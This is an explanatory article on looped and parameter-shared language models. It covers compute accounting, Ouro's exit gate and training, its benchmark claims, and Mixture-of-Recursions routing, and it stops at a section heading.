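# Looped and parameter-shared language models pretrained at scale

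## What is a looped language model, and how can it be compared fairly with a standard one?

A looped language model applies the same block of layers more than once to each token (a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word) before it predicts the next one. Most language models are standard transformers, in which every layer has its own parameters and runs once per token. A looped model reuses the same parameters on each pass, so it can carry out a long computation on each token while taking up little memory. The idea dates from 2018. Since 2025 several groups have used it in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, for models with billions of parameters.

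The extra passes require more compute, and a standard model given the same extra compute would also improve. Whether looping looks better therefore depends a good deal on which standard model it is compared with.

### Layers, hidden states and loops

A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that vector is the model's width, d. As the vector moves through the model and changes, it is called the token's hidden state. Each layer revises the hidden states in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, weighting each by how well it matches the current one. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, typically expanding it to four times the width and shrinking it again. Each stage adds its result to the vector it received. After the last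 layer, an output step turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token that might come next.

Parameters are the numbers inside these operations that training adjusts. In the usual design, a layer of width d has 4d² parameters in its attention stage, in four d × d matrices, and 8d² in its feed-forward stage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this count of about 12d² parameters per layer, which is about 50 million at a width of 2,048.

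During training, the model is given real text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A backward pass computes how the loss would change with each parameter, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to lower it. Researchers average the loss over many tokens and report it in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Competing architectures often differ by only a few hundredths of a nat on text held back from training. A loss 0.05 nats lower means that the model gives the correct token about 5% more probability, as a geometric average.

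A standard language model runs the embedding, then a stack of L layers, then the output step. A looped model, as defined in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on ByteDance's Ouro models, runs the same stack r times in succession before the output step. With r = 1 it is a standard transformer. Each later pass takes as input the hidden states that the previous pass produced, so the same weights can perform different computations. The executed depth, the number of layer applications a token passes through, rises from L to r × L.

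Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, while other designs repeat only some of them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, place a shared block between two unshared layers at the start and two at the end, so that the outer layers can specialise in taking in tokens and making the prediction. Before every loop, a small extra layer mixes the output of the opening layers back into the hidden state. Designs also differ in the order of repetition. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, call running three layers as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 a model-loop, and running them as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 a layer-loop. Both orders involve six layer applications and the same nominal compute.

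### Where the idea came from

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied one shared block of attention and feed-forward processing repeatedly to all positions in a text at once. They wanted better generalisation, since standard transformers failed at simple tasks such as copying a string longer than any in the training data. After training on strings of 40 digits, their model got 91% of the characters right on strings of 400, compared with 53% for a standard transformer, but it reproduced only 35% of the strings in full. They also added a halting mechanism, which lets each position stop after its own number of passes. They point out that with a fixed number of passes, the Universal Transformer is a multi-layer transformer whose layers all have the same weights.

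*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shared weights to save memory. It started from BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and gave all its layers a single set of weights. At 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the parameter count fell from 334 million to 18 million, with a smaller embedding table accounting for about 27 million of the reduction. In a 12-layer version, sharing all the layer weights lowered the average score on five language tests by 1.5 to 2.5 points, and most of the drop came from sharing the feed-forward weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, interest in weight sharing then faded as models grew, and returned because the large models' memory use had become a problem. They give two other motives for Ouro. New training text is running short, so it is attractive to get more out of a fixed number of parameters, and repeated passes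 may serve as latent reasoning, which is intermediate computation that stays in the hidden states and never appears as text.

### What a loop costs

The standard estimate of training cost, which Kaplan and colleagues popularised, is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens,

where FLOPs are floating-point operations, the usual count of computing work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, spells out where the 6 comes from. On the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total is three times 2. The estimate ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, typically under 10% of the total for the models in that paper and a larger share when the text is very long relative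 to the model's width.

For a looped model the important word in the formula is "used". A parameter that runs four times for each token does four times the arithmetic, though memory holds it only once. Schwethelm and colleagues accordingly split the parameters into those that run once, N_once, and those inside the loop, N_rec:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × (N_once + r × N_rec) × training tokens.

If the whole stack is in the loop, N_once is zero and the model uses r times the compute of running the same stack once. With unshared layers at the ends, the multiple is somewhat smaller. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports 2.49 times the FLOPs of a standard model of the same size at three loops and 7.05 times at nine, in both training and inference. Some training recipes save compute by skipping the backward pass for the early loops, but they still run the forward passes. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, where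 each token goes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, the formula counts only the parameters active for that token.

ALBERT shows that reducing a model's parameters can save much more storage than computation. The 24-layer version had about one-eighteenth of BERT's parameters but went through its training data only 1.7 times as fast, because it still had to execute 24 layers.

### A worked example

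The figures below compare three models of width 2,048, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Two are standard transformers, with 24 and 48 layers. The third has 24 layers and runs the whole stack twice. The figures are calculated from 12d² parameters per layer and the factor of 6, and leave out the embedding.

| | 24-layer standard | 24-layer looped twice | 48-layer standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored layers | 24 | 24 | 48 |
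| Stored parameters | 1.21 billion | 1.21 billion | 2.42 billion |
| Executed depth | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Training FLOPs | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 14.5 × 10²⁰ | 14.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Relative training cost | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The looped model takes as much memory as the 24-layer standard model and as much compute to train as the 48-layer one. If its loss falls between theirs, a researcher could accurately report either that looping improves on the 24-layer model without adding parameters or that it does worse than the 48-layer model with the same training compute.

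### Parameter-matched comparisons

A parameter-matched comparison pits the looped model against the 24-layer standard one, which stores the same number of parameters but does half as much computation. If the looped model wins, this shows that a second pass through the same weights improves performance. That matters if memory is the main constraint, as it may be on a phone. It cannot show that looping was a good use of the training budget, because the standard model used only half as much compute.

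The main translation result in *Universal Transformers* compared models with the same number of parameters. The looped model scored 28.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 28.0 for a standard transformer. But a single shared block must be much wider than an ordinary layer to hold as many parameters as a whole stack of them, so each repetition takes correspondingly more computation. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to the recent models. Ouro's larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, so by their reckoning it should be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion.

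### Iso-depth comparisons

The looped model and the 48-layer standard one have the same executed depth, so this is an iso-depth comparison. They also have the same width, so their FLOPs per token match, but the looped model stores half as many parameters. The comparison isolates how much quality is lost when repeated layers replace distinct ones.

Schwethelm and colleagues built a family of models on this principle. Each executes 20 layers, four of them unshared. The other 16 executions come from 16 distinct layers run once, 8 run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. The looped versions have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the standard model's parameters and use nearly the same compute per token. Memory use during text generation also stays about level across the family, because it tends to grow with the number of layer executions. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (2026) applies the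 same kind of match to much larger MoE models, comparing standard baselines of 5 and 10 billion parameters with looped versions that have about half as many.

Matching a standard model of equal depth would already be a success for looping, since it would give the same quality with less memory. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports slightly better results than that. Its looped models store 40% to 56% of the standard model's parameters, excluding the embedding and output tables, and their loss is lower by 0.005, 0.039 and 0.024 nats at three model sizes. Some of that lead may come from the looped models' redesigned residual connections, the additions that carry the hidden state forward. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that a standard model could also adopt a similar modification used in their own experiments, which would probably make the baseline somewhat harder to beat.

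However, a worse result for the looped model at equal depth does not settle whether looping wastes training compute. Looping frees a good deal of memory, but the test does not allow that memory to be used for a model of a different shape.

### Compute-matched comparisons

A compute-matched comparison fixes only the training FLOPs, so several standard models can serve as fair baselines for the looped model. The 48-layer model in the example is one. Another is a 24-layer model with a width of about 2,900, which would have the same 2.42 billion parameters and training FLOPs as the 48-layer model. Kaplan and colleagues found that the balance of depth and width makes little difference when the total number of parameters is fixed. A third option is to train the small 24-layer model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, which matches the looped model in both stored parameters and training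 FLOPs. This requires twice as much text, so it is a natural baseline only where that much text is available.

Researchers can also adjust the looped model to match the baseline. *SMELT* (2026) starts from a 12-layer MoE model of width 1,280 and runs the middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layer executions. To offset the extra six, it reduces the width to 1,056. The looped model then uses 2.9% more FLOPs per token than the baseline and has 0.4% more total parameters, and its memory for earlier tokens during generation is within 4% of the baseline's. Because all three are so close, a difference in quality is hard to attribute to anything but the architecture. However, the looped model is also narrower, so the comparison measures the combined effect of looping and narrowing.

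Anyone who claims that two models are matched also has to say whether they matched FLOPs or measured time. Gao and colleagues match time. They begin with the pair from the example, 48 layers against 24 layers run twice at a width of 2,048, though in an MoE design. The looped model stores half as many layers and, with their method of saving memory during training, about half as many intermediate results. The freed memory lets each chip process a larger batch, which is faster. They use the time saved to train a bigger model, with 27 layers run twice at a width of 2,304. A training step for this model takes about as long as one for the 48-layer baseline, but involves 42% more computation by their leading-order FLOP count. Time is closer to what a laboratory pays for, but it depends on the hardware and on how well the software suits each model. A FLOP count carries over more easily from one cluster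 to another.

ALBERT included an early comparison of models trained for about the same time. After 32 hours, the widest ALBERT averaged 88.7 on the five tests, and BERT averaged 87.2 after 34 hours. The ALBERT model was four times as wide as BERT, had half as many layers and used a different embedding, so the result cannot be credited to weight sharing alone.

A win at matched training compute doesn't show how much compute the finished model needs to run, and it holds only for the budgets tested. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) includes both matched and unmatched comparisons. One set of runs uses nearly equal FLOPs, while the other fixes the layout and lets compute grow with each added loop. An improvement in the second set is therefore weak evidence that looping makes better use of compute.

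Researchers disagree about whether looped models are better only per stored parameter, or also per unit of training compute or time. In a 2020 appendix, Kaplan and colleagues reported that transformers that reuse their weights did slightly better than standard ones at equal parameter counts and slightly worse per FLOP. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with current methods. When training FLOPs are limited and there is room to store more parameters, distinct layers generally give better quality, although one two-loop design came close to the best results once the amount of training text could vary. Gao and colleagues maintain that their looped models substantially outperform standard ones given the same training-time budget.

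## How does Ouro work, and what did its training at scale show?

Ouro is a family of looped models that ByteDance's Seed group built with researchers from several universities. It has base models of 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, and a Thinking version of each that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Each model runs its whole stack of layers up to four times per token. Zhu and colleagues say earlier work on looping reached hundreds of billions of training tokens. They trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion to see whether the benefits of looping would last at the scale on which companies train ordinary models.

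### Four predictions for every token

The 1.4B model stores 24 layers and the 2.6B model stores 48, all of width 2,048. With four loops, each token therefore goes through 96 layer applications in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. The layers are standard except for extra normalisation, which rescales the hidden states to keep the long computation stable.

Ouro predicts the next token after every loop. The hidden state goes to an output step, which all loops share, and also back into the first layer. Four loops therefore produce four predictions of the same token, and in training each prediction has its own next-token loss, L₁ to L₄.

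Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, so it can stop after any of them. Later predictions are usually better, though Zhu and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee a lower loss with each additional loop.

### The exit gate

The exit gate is a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It reads a token's hidden state after loop t and outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the token has not already stopped. To stop at loop 3 a token must first get past loops 1 and 2, so the probabilities of exiting at each loop are

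q₁ = λ₁

q₂ = (1 − λ₁) × λ₂

q₃ = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × λ₃

q₄ = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × (1 − λ₃)

The last loop gets the remaining probability, so the four probabilities add up to 1. When the model is in use, the exit rule adds up the probabilities loop by loop and stops once the total reaches a threshold set by the user, with no random draw. The table shows this calculation for one token, using invented gate values.

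| After loop | Gate output λ | Probability of exiting here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.324 | 0.784 |
| 4 | not needed | 0.216 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this token exits after loop 3. It would exit after loop 2 with a threshold of 0.4, and run through all four loops with a threshold of 0.9. An easier token, with gate outputs of 0.3 and 0.7, has a running total of 0.79 after two loops, so it exits at that point if the threshold is 0.5. Users can trade off accuracy against computation by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

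### Stage I: training the gate with the model

During pretraining the gate and the rest of the model learn together, from one objective:

loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + q₄L₄ − β × H(q), where H(q) = −Σ qₜ log qₜ.

The first four terms add up to the expected loss, which is the average of the four losses weighted by the exit probabilities. H(q) is the entropy of the exit distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the loops. It is zero when one loop has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log 4 or about 1.39, when each loop has probability 1/4. The constant β sets how strongly the objective rewards an even spread.

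Without the entropy term, training would collapse onto the last loop. A weighted average of the four loops' losses is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest loss, which usually belongs to the last loop, so the gate would shift probability there. The earlier loops' predictions would then count for less in the objective and improve less, which would push the gate further toward the last loop. The model would end up always needing four loops.

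With the entropy term, the objective is lowest for given losses when each exit probability qₜ is proportional to exp(−Lₜ/β). If the losses at the four loops are 3.00, 2.70, 2.62 and 2.60, the best exit probabilities are about 0.01, 0.17, 0.37 and 0.45 at β = 0.1, the value in the first phase of Ouro's training. At 0.05, the value in the later phases, they are about 0.00, 0.07, 0.37 and 0.55. The deeper loops still get most of the weight, but the second and third get enough to keep learning. Zhu and colleagues measured a similar pattern in a four-loop model answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with average exit probabilities of 0.0004, 0.086, 0.379 and 0.535.

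Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising departures from a uniform distribution over the loops. PonderNet, an earlier method for learning when to stop, penalised departures from one that favours early exits. Zhu and colleagues object that this confuses learning which inputs need more depth with saving computation. They trained a 776-million-parameter looped model on 20 billion tokens with the uniform distribution and with nine PonderNet-type distributions. The uniform distribution gave the lowest training loss, and the others did worse the more strongly they favoured early exits.

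In the Ouro paper's smallest models, the objective caused the losses of the early loops to rise as training went on. The paper's explanation is that a model with too little capacity gives up some accuracy in its early predictions to improve the later ones, which carry more weight.

### Stage II: training the gate alone

Stage I gives the gate only an indirect signal of when another loop is worthwhile. In stage II, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token, they compare the loss after each loop with the loss after the previous one. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), which tests Ouro's gates, describes how this improvement becomes a soft label between "continue" and "exit". A large drop in loss gives a label close to "continue", and a negligible drop gives one close to "exit". The gate learns to match these labels through binary cross-entropy,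 the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction.

The language model is frozen, so this training cannot make its predictions worse. But the labels are greedy, so they favor stopping when the next loop would help little, even if the loop after that would have helped the token a good deal.

### The training pipeline

Zhu and colleagues built Ouro entirely from public datasets, in five phases.

| Phase | Tokens | Loops | Longest text (tokens) | Main data |
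|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first half | 3 trillion | 8 | 4,000 | Web pages |
| Pretraining, second half | 3 trillion | 4 | 4,000 | Web pages |
| Annealing | 1.4 trillion | 4 | 16,000 | Selected web pages, maths, code |
| Long-context training | 20 billion | 4 | 64,000 | Long documents |
| Mid-training | 300 billion | 4 | 32,000 | Questions with answers and worked solutions |

The Ouro team began with one model of 24 layers and eight loops. Its loss spiked, and its gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the parameters, oscillated. The team suspected that small disturbances were growing as they passed back through the loops, so it cut the number of loops to four. It also raised the batch size from 4 million to 8 million tokens and lowered β.

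At this point, training split into two models. The 1.4B model kept its 24 layers. For the 2.6B model, Zhu and colleagues duplicated the layers to make 48, a procedure called upcycling, and continued training. They report that the change went smoothly and suggest that looped models are well suited to it because their layers are already trained to process their own output. The larger model was thus trained for its first 3 trillion tokens as a smaller model with twice as many loops.

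The later training phases use less web text and more of the kind of material that appears in benchmarks. Annealing, in which the learning rate falls to a tenth of its earlier value, uses 1.4 trillion tokens with a larger share of mathematics and code. In mid-training, 90 billion of the 300 billion tokens come from more than 20 fine-tuning datasets, which Zhu and colleagues filtered to remove overlap with the main benchmarks. The rest repeat earlier data. Both base models were therefore trained on many worked solutions, even though they are not yet called reasoning models.

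Ouro's Thinking versions are the base models fine-tuned for two passes over about 8.3 million examples. Roughly 3.5 million covered math and 3.2 million covered code, with smaller sets for science and conversation.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without a significant gain. Fast text-generation software assumes that every token takes the same path through the model, and early exits violate that assumption. In one attempt, they generated text at full depth and computed the loss at the loop where the gate would have stopped, so the model was learning from tokens that a deeper version of itself had chosen. In another, they fixed the depth at four loops. Training ran normally, but the result was no better than the fine-tuned model. They suspect that models this small had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

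### Does the gate choose well?

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on MMLU with the 1.4B model. When tokens exited after an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored 66% with the stage II gate and about 64% with the stage I gate. With all four loops, it scored 67.35% in one of the paper's tables and 67.45% in another. A simple rule that stops looping once the hidden state barely changes came within one or two points of the stage II gate at moderate depths.

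The Ouro paper uses a fixed loop count as the baseline, which scores 60.4% at two loops and 66.7% at three. A harder baseline is to give a random half of the questions two loops and the other half three, which would score about 63.6% at the same average depth. Compared with this random mixture, the stage II gate gains roughly two and a half points and the stage I gate hardly anything.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of comparison, averaging the gate's output over each question and testing it against random assignments with the same mix of depths. The gate beat random assignment only once, by 88% to 86.1% on 50 questions, which are too few to establish a gain. The author notes that this does not contradict the MMLU result, because there the gate chose a depth for each token and was compared with a single depth for all tokens.

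The gate also looks less useful when Ouro generates text. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that the 2.6B model's average exit probability stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from the fourth loop on, however much noise the experimenters added. If the gate responded strongly to the state of the computation, this probability would vary more. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites work by Olszowiec and colleagues in which Ouro's gate fired several loops after the predicted token had stopped changing. It also cites an engineering test, posted on GitHub and not peer-reviewed, in which the 1.4B model ran about 55% of its loops and lost 7.35 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. These two results are compatible, because a gate can stop too late on most tokens and still lower accuracy by stopping too early on a few important ones.

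According to *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026), Ouro's released code runs every loop for every token and picks out the exit state afterwards. The MMLU figures therefore don't measure time saved. KristianS7, in *Ouro-2.6B*, a community version of the model, warns that later tokens can still attend to keys and values from loops that a real early exit would have skipped. The accuracy figures may thus be somewhat higher than a model that stopped early would achieve, and the extra keys and values take up memory during generation.

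### Accuracy at each loop count

The table gives accuracy in percent when every token takes the same number of loops. OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and science. After the first training phase, the models trained with at most four loops, so the rows for five or more loops test whether they can use more depth than they had in later training.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B base | MMLU, 2.6B base | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking |
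|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Most of the gain from looping comes from the second loop, and the fourth adds about a point. But on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American math competition problems, Ouro's 2.6B Thinking model scored higher with three loops (70.3%) than with four (64.7%).

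Loops beyond the fourth do not keep improving accuracy. The base models lose two or three points on MMLU by the eighth loop, while the 2.6B Thinking model loses almost half its OlympiadBench score. One likely reason for the difference is that a written solution runs to thousands of tokens, each produced by the same unfamiliar computation, so errors can build up. However, Zhu and colleagues found that on a test of harmful requests, both models' answers kept getting safer beyond four loops.

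*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* independently checks the lower rows. Given two attempts at each question in the paper's own set, the 2.6B Thinking model solved 18% with one loop and 70% with four.

Ouro run for a single loop is a poor stand-in for a standard transformer, so the rise from one loop to four is not a good measure of the benefit of looping. Ouro's training gave almost no weight to the first prediction (0.0004 on average in the four-loop model above), whereas a standard model's only prediction gets all of it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a standard model of about the same size from Alibaba, scores 61.0% on MMLU, about 20 points above the 1.4B Ouro at one loop.

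### Benchmark results

Zhu and colleagues mainly compare Ouro with openly available base models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, all of which they ran themselves. The benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks; MATH500, a set of competition math problems; and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Test | Ouro-1.4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
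|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 37.3 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 53.5 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

Zhu and colleagues claim in their abstract that Ouro matches models of up to 12 billion parameters, but in the body of the paper they claim that the smaller Ouro matches 4-billion-parameter models and the larger one matches 8-billion-parameter models. According to the official model card, *Ouro-1.4B*, the smaller model matches standard models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The card that KristianS7 distributes with the larger model gives the same range for that model.

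The 12B figure depends on which model Ouro is compared with. Ouro-2.6B beats Gemma3-12B on nine of the paper's twelve tests, but wins six and loses six against the smaller Qwen3-8B. Ouro-1.4B loses to Qwen3-4B on eight of the twelve, mostly by two to six points. It is fair to say that the two Ouro models perform close to the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, but saying they match them slightly overstates Ouro-1.4B's results.

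Ouro's lead is by far the largest on MATH500, where the 2.6B model scores 28 points higher than Qwen3-8B. This result calls for some caution because the scores seem to depend partly on whether a model writes its answer in the expected form. Gemma3-1B scores 41.0% on MATH500 but only 2.05% on the much easier GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues ran MATH500 with their own software and GSM8K with a public evaluation package. A model trained on billions of tokens of worked solutions in a uniform format may have an advantage when scores depend on the form of the answer.

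The Thinking models' results are also mixed. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scores 65.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 61.3% for Qwen3-4B, but 46.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 51.3%. It also trails Qwen3-4B by nine points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is about one point ahead of Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench and on BeyondAIME, another competition set, but eight points behind on AIME 2024 and 16 behind on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points, but a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Both Ouro models are far ahead of Qwen3-1.7B, which scores 32.0% on AIME 2024.

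### Two to three times as efficient?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these results that Ouro is two to three times as parameter-efficient as standard models. This follows if Ouro's models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters do match standard models with 4 billion and 8 billion, which are 2.9 and 3.1 times as large.

Ouro's savings in parameters do not extend to computation. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic per token as one pass through 10.4 billion, which is 30% more than the 8B model that Ouro is supposed to match. The smaller Ouro does the equivalent of one pass through 5.6 billion, 40% more than a 4B model. Gao and colleagues object to this mismatch.

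Total training compute also depends on the number of tokens. If every token took four loops through 2.6 billion parameters, training would use 6 × 10.4 billion × 7.7 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The 2.6B model's actual training used nearly the same amount, because eight loops of 24 layers and four loops of 48 both make 192 layer applications. The 1.4B model used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ if it had used four loops throughout. The next table compares these estimates with the same calculation for the baselines, using the sizes and token counts that Zhu and colleagues list. It leaves out all fine-tuning and the compute that attention uses to compare tokens.

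| Model | Stored parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 17.3 × 10²³ |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
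| Gemma3-4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Gemma3-12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |

Ouro compares better on these estimates of training compute than on the per-token figures. Ouro-2.6B used less than a third as much training compute as Qwen3-8B and about 60% as much as Gemma3-12B. Ouro-1.4B and Qwen3-1.7B are close in size and used almost the same amount of compute, and Ouro scores higher on all twelve tests. The exception is Gemma3-4B, which Ouro-1.4B beats on ten tests and ties on one, but with almost four times as much compute.

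But these are not controlled comparisons, and the differences between the models bias them in both directions. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro. More text generally makes a better model, so comparing models of the same size favours Qwen3 and may hide part of the benefit of looping. Comparing by training FLOPs favours Ouro, because Qwen3-1.7B saw about 21,000 tokens per parameter, and by then each additional token brings little improvement. A larger standard model trained on less text would have performed better for the same 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs.

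Ouro's training data probably help it on the benchmarks. The later training phases concentrate on mathematics, code and question answering, which most of the tests measure. Zhu and colleagues also dropped Chinese text after the first 6 trillion tokens and used a vocabulary designed for code and the Latin alphabet, so the models had less to learn that these tests do not measure. The benchmark tables cannot show how much of the lead over Qwen3-1.7B comes from these choices and how much from looping.

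### The controlled runs

In one appendix of the Ouro paper, Zhu and colleagues compare looped and standard models trained on the same data, 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained the models at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.36 billion parameters. The comparison is iso-depth, meaning the models are matched in depth: the looped models ran their stack of layers two, four or eight times, and the corresponding standard models had two, four or eight times as many distinct layers.

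The standard model did better in every case. Averaged over six benchmarks, it led the two-loop model by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on model size, and the four-loop model by 2.5 to 3.9. The gap tended to shrink as the models grew. At roughly 1.3 billion parameters, it was 1.7 points for two loops and 2.5 for four. In the two largest sizes, the looped models' scores did not always rise with the number of loops.

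These runs used 20 billion tokens, nearly 400 times fewer than Ouro's own training, and looping might do better in a longer run. The looped models were also trained to make usable predictions after every loop, while the standard models were trained only on their final prediction, so some of the gap may come from training for early exits rather than from sharing weights. On small synthetic tasks that require combining facts, the paper's looped models often matched or beat standard models of equal FLOPs.

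Still, the appendix is the paper's most direct evidence on whether looping is a good use of training compute for ordinary text, and it favours the standard model. A looped model of Ouro's size has about a quarter as many layers and scores 2.5 points lower, which is a worthwhile trade-off where memory is scarce. But the appendix gives no reason to think that four loops beat four times as many distinct layers on the same data. If Ouro keeps up with standard models that took more compute to train, much of the reason is probably its data and training recipe. Training a standard model of about 10 billion parameters on Ouro's 7.7 trillion tokens would test this directly, but the paper does not include such a model.

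## How does Mixture-of-Recursions choose a depth for each token?

Ouro trains every token at full depth and uses an exit gate to determine when to stop. In Mixture-of-Recursions (MoR), depth already varies between tokens during pretraining. A router, a small learned component, sets how many times each token goes through a shared block of layers, and a token that stops early uses no further computation there. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares MoR models at four sizes with standard transformers of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It reports that from 360 million parameters upwards, MoR matches or beats the standard model at equal training FLOPs, with about a third of the parameters. The paper's figures support this for short training runs, but the advantage shrinks as training gets longer.

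### Which layers repeat

Bae and colleagues first tested which layers to share, without routing. Their Cycle pattern is a model-loop (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) and their Sequence pattern is a layer-loop (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). The "Middle" version of each shares all layers except the first and last, which keep their own parameters. The table shows the loss after 10 billion tokens for designs based on the 360M model. Parameter counts exclude embeddings.

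| Design | Stored parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32 layers | 315 million | 2.847 |
| Standard, 10 layers | 98 million | 2.945 |
| Cycle, three loops | 98 million | 2.936 |
| Sequence, three loops | 98 million | 3.025 |
| Middle-Cycle, three loops | 118 million | 2.876 |
| Middle-Sequence, three loops | 118 million | 2.975 |

The model-loops did better than the layer-loops by about 0.1 nats. Sequence did worse than the ten-layer standard model, which has the same number of parameters and uses a third of the computation. The order matters less for a pretrained model. When Bae and colleagues looped a pretrained 360M model twice and trained it further, Sequence did better than Cycle.

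Mixture-of-Recursions (MoR) uses Middle-Cycle sharing. The 360M version has an opening layer, a block of ten shared layers and a closing layer, so a token that loops through the block all three times passes through 32 layers in total, the same number as in the standard model.

### Expert-choice routing

The names of the two routing schemes come from mixture-of-experts models, with each loop playing the part of an expert. In expert-choice routing, each loop selects its tokens. Before the loop, the router computes a score g between 0 and 1 from each token's hidden state. The highest-scoring tokens go through the block, and their hidden states become

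new state = g × block(old state) + old state.

The other tokens keep their hidden states unchanged until the closing layer. Ranking provides no gradient, so the router learns through g, which scales the block's output.

A token can enter a loop only if it went through the previous one. With three loops, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds of all tokens go through the second, and one-third go through the third. The average token therefore goes through two loops.

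The next table traces the sentence "The old bridge collapsed without warning" through three loops. Each word is treated as one token, and the scores are invented. The second loop has room for four tokens and the third for two.

| Token | Loop 1 | Score before loop 2 | Loop 2 | Score before loop 3 | Loop 3 | Total loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | runs | 0.10 | stops | – | – | 1 |
| old | runs | 0.35 | stops | – | – | 1 |
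| bridge | runs | 0.90 | runs | 0.40 | stops | 2 |
| collapsed | runs | 0.95 | runs | 0.85 | runs | 3 |
| without | runs | 0.60 | runs | 0.75 | runs | 3 |
| warning | runs | 0.80 | runs | 0.30 | stops | 2 |

The model uses the computation at each position to predict the next token, so even a simple word like "without" may need three loops if the token after it is hard to predict.

### How the ranking leaks information

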